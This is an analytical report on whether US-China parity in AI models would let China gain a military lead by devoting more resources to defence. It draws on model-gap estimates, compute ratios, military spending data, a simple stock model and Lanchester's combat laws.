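# Whether US-China parity in AI would last as a military balance if China put more of its resources to military use

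## The claim and the current gap in AI

The United States and China are the only two countries with well-funded companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of national strength. American companies are some months ahead of Chinese ones and have far more compute, the computing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Many people in American politics want to keep that lead or widen it. One of their reasons is that if the lead vanished, the two countries might not stay equally strong, because one of them might put more of its resources to military use.

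Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made that argument in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and many people concluded that US limits on chip sales to China had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the limits now mattered more than before. Most of the essay deals with chips and training costs, and the military argument takes up part of one paragraph.

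### Amodei's argument

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that, all else equal, training an AI system with more compute gives smoothly better results across a wide range of tasks. Training also gets cheaper every year, but companies spend the savings on smarter models, so the total cost keeps rising. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips by then, but it was unclear whether China would.

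Amodei wrote that if China gets millions of chips, the world will be bipolar, with both the United States and China having AI that drives rapid advances in science and technology. If it does not, he expected a unipolar world, at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies have such systems. He was unsure how long that would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

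In the unipolar world, the American advantage comes from AI itself, because progress in AI speeds up further progress. In the bipolar world, the two countries' AI capabilities roughly cancel out, so their other resources decide the military balance. Amodei wrote that a bipolar world "would not necessarily be balanced indefinitely", because China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military applications. Combined with its large industrial base and "military-strategic advantages", this might give China a commanding lead.

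The passage packs five claims together, and each of them could be wrong while the others are right:

- China and the United States reach AI parity, a state of affairs in which their best models are about equally capable.
- China puts more talent, capital and focus than the United States into military uses of AI.
- China's industrial base gives it a further advantage.
- China has military-strategic advantages as well, which Amodei does not name.
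- All this together is enough for a commanding lead, "not just for AI but for everything".

Amodei wrote that it "seems likely that China could" direct more resources to military use, which is a judgement about what China is able to do. He would not be proved wrong if China had this ability and didn't use it. "More" might mean a larger total or a larger military share, the fraction of a country's money, people or compute that goes to military purposes. A country with fewer resources than its rival can have a larger military share and still put less in total to military use.

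Amodei also offered no evidence for the military premises. He repeated a report, which he said might not be true, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, put their cost at about $1 billion, and said roughly what one Claude model had cost to train. He gave no figures for defence budgets, engineers in military work or factory output, which is perhaps to be expected in an essay whose stated purpose was to defend export controls. When he returned to the Chinese threat in September 2026, Bauschard (2026) objected in *The Race to What?* that the case was still "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asked how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, logistics and alliances, although the 2025 passage does mention industry.

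### What makes a world bipolar

Amodei used "bipolar" for a world in which two countries have very powerful AI. International relations scholars use the word more broadly, for a system in which two states are far stronger than all the others. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, proposed a test for such a system in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024). She took the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990, checked which measures of national strength identified them, and worked out the level a state had to reach to count as one. Under her test, a superpower is one of the strongest states in the world, with a large gap between it and the next in rank.

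China passes Lind's test for a great power and exceeds the Soviet Union at its peak on most of the measures. Japan and Germany have great-power economies but seem unlikely to build armed forces to match. India and Russia come close to the economic threshold but fall far short on military spending. By this test, the world was already bipolar in 2024, regardless of what happened to China's chip supply.

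Lind's history also shows how unequal the two powers in a bipolar world can be. At its height, the Soviet economy was only about 44 per cent the size of the American one, yet the Soviet Union kept the United States in an exhausting military competition for decades. This supports Amodei's claim that bipolar need not mean balanced, but it gives less support to his conclusion. If a state with less than half its rival's output could hold its own for that long, China would gain anything like command only if its edge in military AI were very large, or if AI mattered far more than economic size did in the Cold War. Amodei believes AI does matter that much. Lind's data cannot settle the question because they end before such systems existed.

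The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would have to turn AI into military strength. Military-civil fusion is the state policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve the armed forces, and having the armed forces support them in return. Amodei did not mention the policy, but it is the most obvious reason to think that China "could" redirect civilian talent and money. Every large military power does some of this, which is generally called civil-military integration. The argument therefore works only if China is better at it than the United States, or willing to take it further.

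### The claim without parity

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, sets out this worry at greater length by describing two hypothetical futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls and American models lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it doesn't tighten them, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. The Chinese government then gets its near-frontier AI adopted across the economy and the armed forces faster than the United States does with its own, and the balance of power shifts towards China even though its models are slightly worse.

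In the 2025 version of the argument, China started from parity and pulled ahead by committing more resources. In the 2026 version, China never reaches parity, and its advantage comes from adopting AI faster. The 2026 condition on models is easier to meet, since China is already roughly a few months behind. But the argument now depends on faster adoption, and the evidence for that is contested. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, for one, has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

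Anthropic reports that the PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support offensive cyber operations. It also reports that PLA strategists see "intelligentization", their term for building forces around AI, as the way to catch up with the US military and then pass it. This is evidence of intent and some purchases, but it does not show that China puts a larger share of its AI effort to military use than the United States does.

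Another of Anthropic's statements is hard to reconcile with its own scenario. Anthropic writes that a government that controls a model with some new ability in targeting or swarm coordination can field that ability "in weeks, not years". If that were true of every government, adoption would hardly be an obstacle and the side with the better models would win, which in the scenario is the American side. The statement is compatible with China gaining from faster adoption only if China needs weeks and the United States needs much longer, and Anthropic does not argue for that.

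Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it writes about, and it is arguing for controls. Most of its statements still give models priority. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the company, said that American military leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier. The 2026 paper calls model intelligence the most important front of the competition, but not sufficient on its own.

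The size of the American lead has since become important for AI safety too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on safety can keep up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him as saying that the lead over China limits how much they can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed by more than the lead. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

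### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators usually express the gap in months. They take a new Chinese model, find the American model it matches, and count back to that model's release. But the new model's score mostly falls between those of two American models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the lag then comes out too short or too long, depending on which of the two is chosen. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, though this hides sudden changes of pace.

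DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking skills, it performed between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). The lag can therefore be put at about eight months or about five, depending on which US model is used for comparison.

American models have held a fairly steady lead over several years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had matched American models that were seven to ten months older.

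Estimates from 2026 vary around that average. DeepSeek conceded that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the same model and put the lag at about eight months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 did worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's technical report, which would explain at least some of the difference. In hacking, AISI found that the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

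The US lead in AI seemed to disappear for a few weeks in the summer. In July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one set of coding tests, and Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world. By mid-September the model had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

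Kimi K3 looked much weaker on tests of hacking ability, which bear more directly on military use than general rankings do. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the two governments' institutes, tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned one into full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, though it completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged between 28 and 29 steps. The institutes call these results preliminary, and the margin of error for Kimi K3 is wide.

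Two comparisons of Chinese and American models from the autumn seem to conflict. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of scores on LiveBench, a public test, where DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. LiveBench is a single test, while Artificial Analysis's index is broad, and its makers had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Anthropic had also released a stronger model between the two comparisons. Neither comparison measures how far behind China is in time.

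Estimates of the gap in months are more consistent. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that places Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is no longer the strongest American model. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in December 2026, puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. This is probably the best single estimate for models the public can use, and it is close to the average gap since 2023.

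The gap may well widen in 2027. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for Chinese companies that rent large amounts of advanced American computing power abroad. Soon afterwards Reuters reported, according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, that Z.ai might have to delay its next flagship model into 2027 and that Moonshot's major releases could come a year or more apart instead of six months. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, the gap could reach nine months.

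All of these comparisons, including CAISI's trend lines, leave out models that companies have not released publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners, and in September OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns. Omitting such American models makes public rankings understate the American lead, while omitting unreleased Chinese models would make them overstate it. Anthropic notes that Chinese developers, who used to publish most of their best work, have begun to hold it back. Nobody outside the companies, and perhaps their governments, can measure either effect. Theft adds another uncertainty. Parrack (2026) warns in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that American companies are not on course to protect their models against a foreign state, which could wipe out much of the lead overnight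 by copying one.

### The gap in compute

The United States is much further ahead in compute, although published ratios range from 9:1 to 50:1. Much of the spread is because some ratios compare the computing power each country can use, while others compare what each country makes.

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, puts the American advantage in computing power in use at about 9 to 1, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to 1. Anthropic's May paper quotes an estimate that the ratio would be 11 to 1 if the United States restricted Chinese access further. Anthropic also cites an analysis of company plans for chip production, in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes 4 per cent as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Those figures compare only two companies, and Google and Amazon also make their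 own chips. 80,000 Hours gives a production ratio of about 50 to 1 between the two countries.

China can use far more computing power than it makes because so much of that power comes from American chips. According to 80,000 Hours, they will supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally, smuggle some, and rent the largest share in data centres abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2026 they also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are meant for games and design work and fall just under the export limits.

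Those purchases show that Amodei's "millions of chips" is a poor threshold if it only counts chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT will perform 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) at the low precision that suits running finished models, while Tom's Hardware lists 50 petaflops for Nvidia's Rubin R200. By these figures, a million Rubin chips would provide 25 times as much compute as a million Ascends. Amodei's condition therefore makes more sense as a claim about total compute, and China has not met it on that measure.

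Based on compute alone, researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect Chinese models to lag American ones by about 13 months, twice the observed lag. Distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, may explain much of the difference. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to it. If the estimate is right, the six-month lag is weak evidence that China could soon catch up, because distillation requires a stronger model to imitate.

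Parity is a hypothesis in Amodei's argument and does not describe the world at the end of 2026. Even if two countries have equally good models, one may be able to run far more AI than the other. Parrack considers a case in which American and Chinese models are equally capable but the compute ratio stays where it is. The United States could then still run about nine times as much AI as China, and could use part of it for military work. Amodei's bipolar world assumes that China has millions of chips, which would remove this advantage or at least reduce it.

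## How equal AI could produce unequal military power

Amodei does not explain how the Chinese advantages he lists would combine if China reached AI parity, how large a lead they would give it or how long that lead would take to appear. This report uses the simple model below to illustrate these points. Its numbers are invented and are not estimates for China or the United States.

### A model of two military build-ups

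Each year a country adds to its military strength. The addition equals its resources, times its military share, times its conversion efficiency, which is how much usable strength it gets from each unit of resources it puts to military use. Over the same year it loses a fixed fraction of the strength it already has, because equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Write *M* for the stock of strength, *R* for resources, *s* for the military share, *e* for conversion efficiency and *d* for the fraction lost:

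yearly change in *M* = *R* × *s* × *e* − *d* × *M*

A small stock grows, because the additions exceed the losses, and it goes on growing until the losses catch up. At that point *M* = *R* × *s* × *e* ÷ *d*. If strength wears out equally fast in both countries, *d* drops out of the comparison between them:

*M*₁ ÷ *M*₂ = (*R*₁ ÷ *R*₂) × (*s*₁ ÷ *s*₂) × (*e*₁ ÷ *e*₂)

The long-run balance is the product of three ratios. It does not depend on the two countries' initial stocks, so a country that starts far behind still ends up ahead if the product favors it. This remains true when both economies grow at the same rate, but if one keeps growing faster, the balance never settles.

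For example, if a larger economy has resources of 130 and a military share of 3 per cent, and a smaller one has resources of 100 and a military share of 4.5 per cent, the larger spends 3.9 a year on its military and the smaller 4.5. If both turn money into usable forces equally well, the smaller economy eventually has about 15 per cent more military strength. If it is only 0.8 times as efficient as its rival, its spending adds the equivalent of 3.6 a year and it ends up about 8 per cent weaker. The two end up equal when its relative efficiency is 0.87, so a fairly modest inefficiency is enough to cancel the smaller economy's lead, even though its military share is 50 per cent higher.

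In this model, AI can affect military power through conversion efficiency. Suppose the smaller country's efficiency is 0.8 only because its rival has better AI. AI parity then raises it to 1, which reverses the two countries' order in military power. If AI later makes both armed forces ten times as effective, the ratio between them stays the same. Amodei's argument is sound in that equal AI can remove an advantage that was offsetting an inequality, even if it doesn't create one.

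However, a 15 per cent lead is not commanding. To be twice as strong as its rival, the smaller economy would need a military share of 7.8 per cent if the two converted resources equally efficiently, and 9.75 per cent if its efficiency were 0.8 times its rival's. The model also treats the three ratios as independent, which favours the country with the larger military share. A government that moves engineers and money out of civilian industry may slow the growth of its resources, and the last engineers it moves are probably less useful to the armed forces than the first.

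The RAND Corporation study *Long-Term Economic and Military Trends, 1950-2010* (Wolf, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 1989) used much the same method. It projected the national product of 15 countries and multiplied it by an assumed military share to estimate military spending. It then added the part spent on weapons and structures to a stock that loses 3.5 per cent of its value a year, a rate chosen because it roughly reproduced the American record. The study projected that China's military spending would rise from 18 per cent of the American level in 1990 to 47 per cent in 2010. China's stock of weapons and structures would rise only from 20 to 38 per cent of the American level, because it would still include purchases from earlier years, when China spent less.

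The calculations were only as reliable as the guesses behind them. Wolf and colleagues also projected that the Soviet Union would have the world's second-largest military stock in 2010, but the country broke up two years after they published.

Any model of this kind adds up things that have no common unit. *The Business of War and the Mismeasurement of Military Might* (Economics from the Top Down, 2026) illustrates the problem with an armed force that has 1,000 rifles and two aircraft carriers, whose technology has to be combined into a single total. Economists usually do this using prices. Hildebrandt's *Military Expenditure, Force Potential, and Relative Military Power* (1980) builds an index of strength that way, but it also quotes the defence analyst Andrew Marshall's complaint that most measures of military power are "mere tabulations of forces of various sorts" and do not show how one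 country's forces would fare against another's. *M* can therefore be used to work out which way a balance moves when one factor changes, but not to predict who would win a war.

### How fast the balance could tip

After a country changes its military share, its stock moves towards the new long-run level quickly at first and then more slowly. If a fraction *d* of the stock wears out each year, the stock covers half the distance in about 0.69 ÷ *d* years. That is about 14 years if 5 per cent wears out each year, and about three and a half years if 20 per cent does.

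Suppose the smaller economy in the example has always had a military share of 2 per cent and now raises it to 4.5 per cent, with equal conversion efficiency. At 5 per cent wear, the larger economy has a stock of 78, while the smaller one's stock starts at 40 and rises towards 90. The smaller economy adds more than its rival from the first year, but takes between 28 and 29 years to overtake it. At 20 per cent wear, it overtakes after about seven years. Someone who looked only at yearly spending would date the change to the first year in both cases.

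The realistic rate depends on the equipment. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the depreciation rates it uses for American assets. The last column gives the results of applying the formula above to those rates, rounded to the nearest half-year.

| Asset | Share of value lost each year | Years to cover half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Surface ships | 5.5% | 12.5 |
| Submarines | 6.6% | 10.5 |
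| Tanks and other combat vehicles | 8.25% | 8.5 |
| Fighter airframes | 8.25–11% | 6.5–8.5 |
| Electronic countermeasures | 23.6% | 3 |
| Business software | 33–55% | 1.5–2 |

These are accounting rates. BEA bases depreciation on second-hand prices where it can, but warships have almost no second-hand market, so it divides a standard factor of 1.65 by an assumed service life (30 years for a surface ship). Hildebrandt assumed a life of 12 years for aircraft in 1980, whereas BEA assumes 15 to 25 for most airframes. Neither figure reflects military usefulness very well, since an old destroyer with new missiles may be worth more than expected for its age, and a jammer loses most of its value when the enemy changes frequency.

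BEA's list has no separate category for drones. Large reusable drones are aircraft with a lot of electronics, which would put their depreciation between 10 and 25 per cent a year. One-way attack drones are closer to ammunition. *Consumption of Fixed Capital on Military Expenditures and the Definition of Catastrophes*, a 2012 note for the UN's Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, explains that national accounts treat single-use items such as missiles and bombs as inventories. The note would count exceptional wartime losses separately from ordinary wear. A stock of one-way drones hardly wears out in peacetime, though it does become obsolete, and in a war the armed forces may use it up in weeks. After that, the balance depends much more on how many drones each side makes per month than on how many it had at the start.

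A higher military share could therefore shift the balance in software and electronics within a few years, but would take decades to shift it in fleets. Amodei wrote only that a bipolar world would not stay balanced "indefinitely", which is consistent with either timescale. His worry is more urgent if software and cheap drones decide wars than if ships and submarines do. When equipment wears out quickly, a lead is also easier to lose, because a rival that raises its own share can catch up just as fast.

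AI research adds a further delay to gains in military strength. Hildebrandt leaves research spending out of his index of current strength because research improves only the equipment a country buys later. If AI designs a better submarine, the fleet improves only as new boats replace old ones. New software for existing submarines is an exception, and may be the main way AI changes armed forces quickly.

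### Lanchester's square law

Two countries can have the same total strength even if one has many cheap units and the other has a few good ones. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916 that numbers matter more than quality in modern battle. If he was right, AI parity gives the side with more units a larger advantage than the model above implies.

*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) derives the square law from the rate at which each side loses units. Red has *R* units, each of which destroys *r* green units per hour, and green has *G* units, each of which destroys *g* red units per hour. Red therefore loses *g* × *G* units an hour and green loses *r* × *R*. Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that *rR*² − *gG*² stays constant during the battle. If it is positive at the start, it stays positive, so only green can run out of units. Each side's fighting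 strength is therefore the quality of its units (*r* or *g*) times the square of their number. Numbers count twice because an extra unit adds to its own side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over one more target.

In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but green's units are three times as good. Red's strength is four to green's three, so red wins with half its units surviving. A side needs units more than four times as good to beat a force twice its size.

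Better AI is one of the few things that might give a smaller force such an advantage, through more accurate weapons and faster decisions. Under AI parity the advantage disappears, *r* and *g* become equal, and the side with more units wins, possibly by a lot. If one side has 15 per cent more units of the same kind and quality, the square law implies that it destroys the other side and keeps half its own force. Under Lanchester's linear law, which he proposed for hand-to-hand fighting and for unaimed fire into an area, strength rises only in proportion to numbers, and the same side would keep 13 per cent of its force.

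Cheap drones look even better under the square law. MacKay shows that the strength of a mixed force is its average quality times the square of its total number. A force of 100 units of quality 1 has a strength of 10,000. Adding 100 decoys that cannot fire halves the average quality but doubles the number, so the strength rises to 20,000, because half of the enemy's shots now hit decoys. This works only if the enemy cannot tell decoys from weapons, and AI could help with that. Putting the *M* of the previous model into the square law would be a mistake, though. MacKay criticises a similar practice in military teaching, which counts a tank as 30 soldiers before squaring. This squares quality as well as number, when the law squares only number.

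The law has a poor record against real battles. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, note that it has led to more than 700 theoretical developments, yet nobody has validated it for complex land battles. They summarise an earlier test on daily figures from Kursk, the German-Soviet tank battle of 1943, in which the linear law explained 62 per cent of the variation in losses and the square law 29 per cent. When the battle was split into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawals, all the laws explained about 80 per cent. But using the average losses in each phase did equally well, so what the troops were doing mattered a great deal and their numbers added little.

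Pincombe and colleagues then ran their own test. If the square law held, the outnumbered side on a given day should have suffered relatively heavier losses. They found the opposite, with a correlation of −0.7 instead of a positive one. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired did not depend on how many German soldiers were there, contrary to the law's assumption that more soldiers means more shooting. Planning may explain part of the pattern, since commanders send more troops where they expect heavier losses.

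Other tests also found little support for Lanchester's laws. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) gave soldiers, tanks and artillery different weights. With those weights, none of the laws explained more than about 30 per cent of the variation, according to Pincombe and colleagues. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) found that neither the square nor the linear law fits the German offensive of 1944–45. *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (Dupuy Institute, 2016) counts nine tests using the institute's records of past battles, none of which established the square law.

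MacKay thinks this is to be expected, because the square law assumes a general mêlée in which every unit can fire at every other, while battles with good daily records tend to be strings of small engagements. Tactics can also overturn the result the law predicts. In his example, if green fights the two halves of the red force one after the other, green wins with nearly 60 per cent of its units left. And a small force of much better units may have so many targets at the start that the battle begins under something closer to the linear law, which suits the smaller force.

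A more flexible formula raises the number of forces to a power estimated from the data. MacKay reports one fit over a range of battles that puts this power at about 0.7, well below two. A 15 per cent advantage in numbers would then be worth about 10 per cent in strength. A war between the United States and China would also involve many long-range missiles, which fit the law badly because one accurate salvo can sink a ship before it fires.

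Lanchester had air combat in mind, and most of these tests concern land battles from the 1940s, so drone swarms over open water might still fit his square law better. But the evidence supports only the weaker claim that, when quality is equal, numbers matter more than they did before. Nobody has measured how much more, so it would be unwise to base a forecast of Chinese dominance on the square law.

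### When compute does the work of researchers

Amodei lists talent first among the resources China could redirect to military use. In the same passage, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he expects both powers to have "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI systems that do the work of huge numbers of very able people. These two ideas are in tension, because if AI does most of the research, human talent is no longer scarce, and the number of researchers a country can put on weapons depends mainly on how much compute it assigns to that work.

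In that case, the share of compute a country puts to military use matters instead of the share of its human talent. Equal models that run equally efficiently need the same compute for each AI worker, so a country's military AI workforce is proportional to its total compute multiplied by the military share. If one country has ten times as much compute as the other and puts 5 per cent of it to military use, the other must put 50 per cent of its own compute to military use to keep level.

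The share of its AI compute that China would need for military use to match the United States rises quickly with the gap in total compute. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) puts American companies' share of the world's AI compute at about 70 per cent and Chinese companies' share at about 10 per cent. At that seven-to-one ratio, China would need to devote 35 per cent of its compute to match an American 5 per cent. At nine to one it would need 45 per cent, at 16 to one 80 per cent, and beyond 20 to one even all of its compute would not be enough. A country can offset a large economic disadvantage with a larger military share when the shares start at 3 or 4 per cent, because it has plenty of room to raise its own before reaching the limit of 100 per cent.

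The switch from human to AI labour would be gradual. For example, a country might have 150,000 human researchers on military work while its rival has 100,000 but ten times the compute, with both putting the same share of compute to military use. When the rival's military AI does the work of 10,000 people, the first country's does the work of 1,000, so the first country leads by 151,000 to 110,000. The two are level when the rival's AI does the work of about 56,000 people. When it does the work of a million, the rival leads by 1.1 million to 250,000. China's ability to direct engineers into military work would therefore help most in the early years of powerful AI and progressively less later, unless its compute catches up.

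Staying at the frontier also uses compute. If matching the best models takes 5 units a year, a country with 100 units has 95 left to run them, and a country with 10 units has 5 left. A ten-to-one lead in total compute becomes a 19-to-one lead in compute for running models. Distillation weakens this effect by reducing the compute needed to catch up. The American figure should also be lower, because companies have already promised much of that compute to customers.

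Governments can reassign compute far more quickly than they can retrain engineers or build shipyards. The same chips can run a commercial chatbot one day and help write missile software the next, if the government has the power to order it and the military data are ready. The share of compute that a country devotes to military use in peacetime is therefore a weak guide to the share it would devote in wartime. In an emergency, the country with more total compute would have more to reassign, at least in theory.

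However, more AI workers do not produce proportionally more results, because they duplicate one another's work and many projects have steps that must happen in order. If results grow only with the square root of the workforce, ten times the compute yields about 3.2 times the research. That is still a large advantage, but a rival could overcome it with an edge of similar size elsewhere.

### Parity in models, in compute and in use

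Amodei's phrase "parity in AI systems" can mean parity in models, in compute or in use, and his argument changes depending on the meaning. So far, "AI parity" has referred to parity in models. Two countries have parity in compute if they can train and run about the same amount of AI. They have parity in use if their armed forces get about the same benefit from the AI available to them.

If China reached parity in both models and compute, Parrack's reasoning about shares would apply in full. A country that put 10 per cent of its compute to military use would have twice the military AI workforce of one that put in 5 per cent. With parity in models alone, the case he considers, benchmark scores would look the same, but the United States would keep the larger military AI workforce unless China's military share were many times the American share.

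*The Myth of the AI Race* likewise separates models, computing infrastructure and the integration of AI into factories and military platforms, and points out that a lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. It considers the most likely outcome to be an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different parts of AI. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures national power in AI by a country's total compute, alongside separate counts of its frontier models in the newest generation, the last three and all generations. It compares this to air power, where a few aircraft of the latest generation may beat a larger fleet of old ones. The paper's model assumes that total compute makes a country powerful, so it cannot serve as evidence for that claim. Keeping the counts separate is still sensible, because a single index would hide differences in compute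 and models between countries that look equal overall.

Their model also includes electricity, water and skilled staff, and a shortage of any of these can leave chips idle. Electricity may matter most for China. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China adds more generating capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. If electricity rather than chips became the limit on AI, the American lead in compute could shrink.

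Even with equal models and compute, one country's forces may use less capable AI if their models take longer to approve. Graylin writes that a model can need more than 12 months to get American accreditation for secret military work. He cites reports that US forces planned their recent operations against Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old. He also says Chinese agencies face far fewer delays in testing, but gives no figures. If he is right about the American delay and Chinese models trail by six and a half months, Chinese forces would be using the more capable model whenever their own approval took less than five and a half months. An armed force can, however, shorten its approval time by changing its own rules.

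Factories and physical tests also limit how much AI can speed up weapons development in either country. Suppose a new missile takes five years, with one year for design and four for testing and production. A country with ten times its rival's AI workforce might cut the design year to about five weeks. It would then field the missile in 4.1 years, 18 per cent less time than its rival. But if the rival could test and build twice as fast, it would need only three years and would finish first.

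Slow factories and test ranges would reduce an advantage in AI labour whichever country had it. At present that is mainly the United States, so this bottleneck weakens the best reply to Amodei's argument as well as the argument itself. The effect of the bottleneck also varies by type of weapon. Finding flaws in an enemy's software needs almost no manufacturing and little physical testing, so the bottleneck should barely reduce the advantage of having more compute. Submarines need a great deal of both. Drones fall in between, because AI can rewrite their software overnight but factories still have to make their motors.

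## What each country spends on military power and military AI

Amodei thought China could probably direct more capital to military use than the United States could. In 2025 the United States spent more on its military than China did, both in total and as a share of its resources.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, or 3.1 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). It estimates that China spent $336 billion, or 1.7 per cent of GDP. The United States therefore spent 2.8 times as much as China in total, and nearly twice as much as a share of GDP.

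A year earlier the United States had spent 3.2 times as much. The ratio fell partly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine in 2025, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. But China's spending has also grown faster over the longer term, rising by 62 per cent after inflation between 2016 and 2025, while American spending rose by 11 per cent. If both kept up those rates, China would match American spending in about 25 years.

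China spent the same share of its output on its military in 2025 as it had on average over the previous nine years, so its military spending has grown because its economy has. This fits the government's stated policy. A PLA spokesperson said that China coordinates the development of its defence with economic growth, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. The official budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan ($277 billion), 7 per cent more than in 2025, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

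CSIS expects nearly $1.09 trillion of American defence and related spending for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. President Trump requested $1.5 trillion for 2027. Newsmax's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Includes $750 Billion for Ships, Jets* (2026) reports that $350 billion of that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a budget bill without the other party's votes. *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (Rainey, 2026) reports that by late October officials doubted the bill would pass and were planning for about $1.1 trillion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $1.07 trillion, or 3.22 per cent of GDP, in a bill that does not cover nuclear weapons programmes or military construction. American spending will probably stay above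 3 per cent of GDP even without the $350 billion.

### Why estimates of Chinese spending differ

China's official defence budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or about $232 billion. Most outside experts think China spends more than that. Their estimates for recent years range from about $300 billion to more than $700 billion, depending on what they count and how they convert yuan into dollars.

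The Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) adds several items to China's official defence budget, including defence research, veterans' affairs and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. Its total for 2024 is $304–377 billion, 32 to 63 per cent above the official figure. A year earlier, the department estimated $330–450 billion (Bertuca, 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). The earlier range is probably higher mainly because it took purchasing power into account as well as market exchange rates. Chinese spending did not fall between the two estimates.

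China's spending on military research is especially hard to count. *Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma, 2024) calculates that 131 billion of the 379 billion yuan that China's central government budgeted for science and technology went to agencies that do not publish their accounts, such as the Ministry of State Security and the space administration. It assumes that 90 per cent of this, or 118 billion yuan, was military. It also assumes that the universities with the closest military ties spend half of their research money on defence, in line with the 52 per cent it found at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, assumes a military share of only 10 per cent for government research institutes. Nobody outside the Chinese government can check these percentages.

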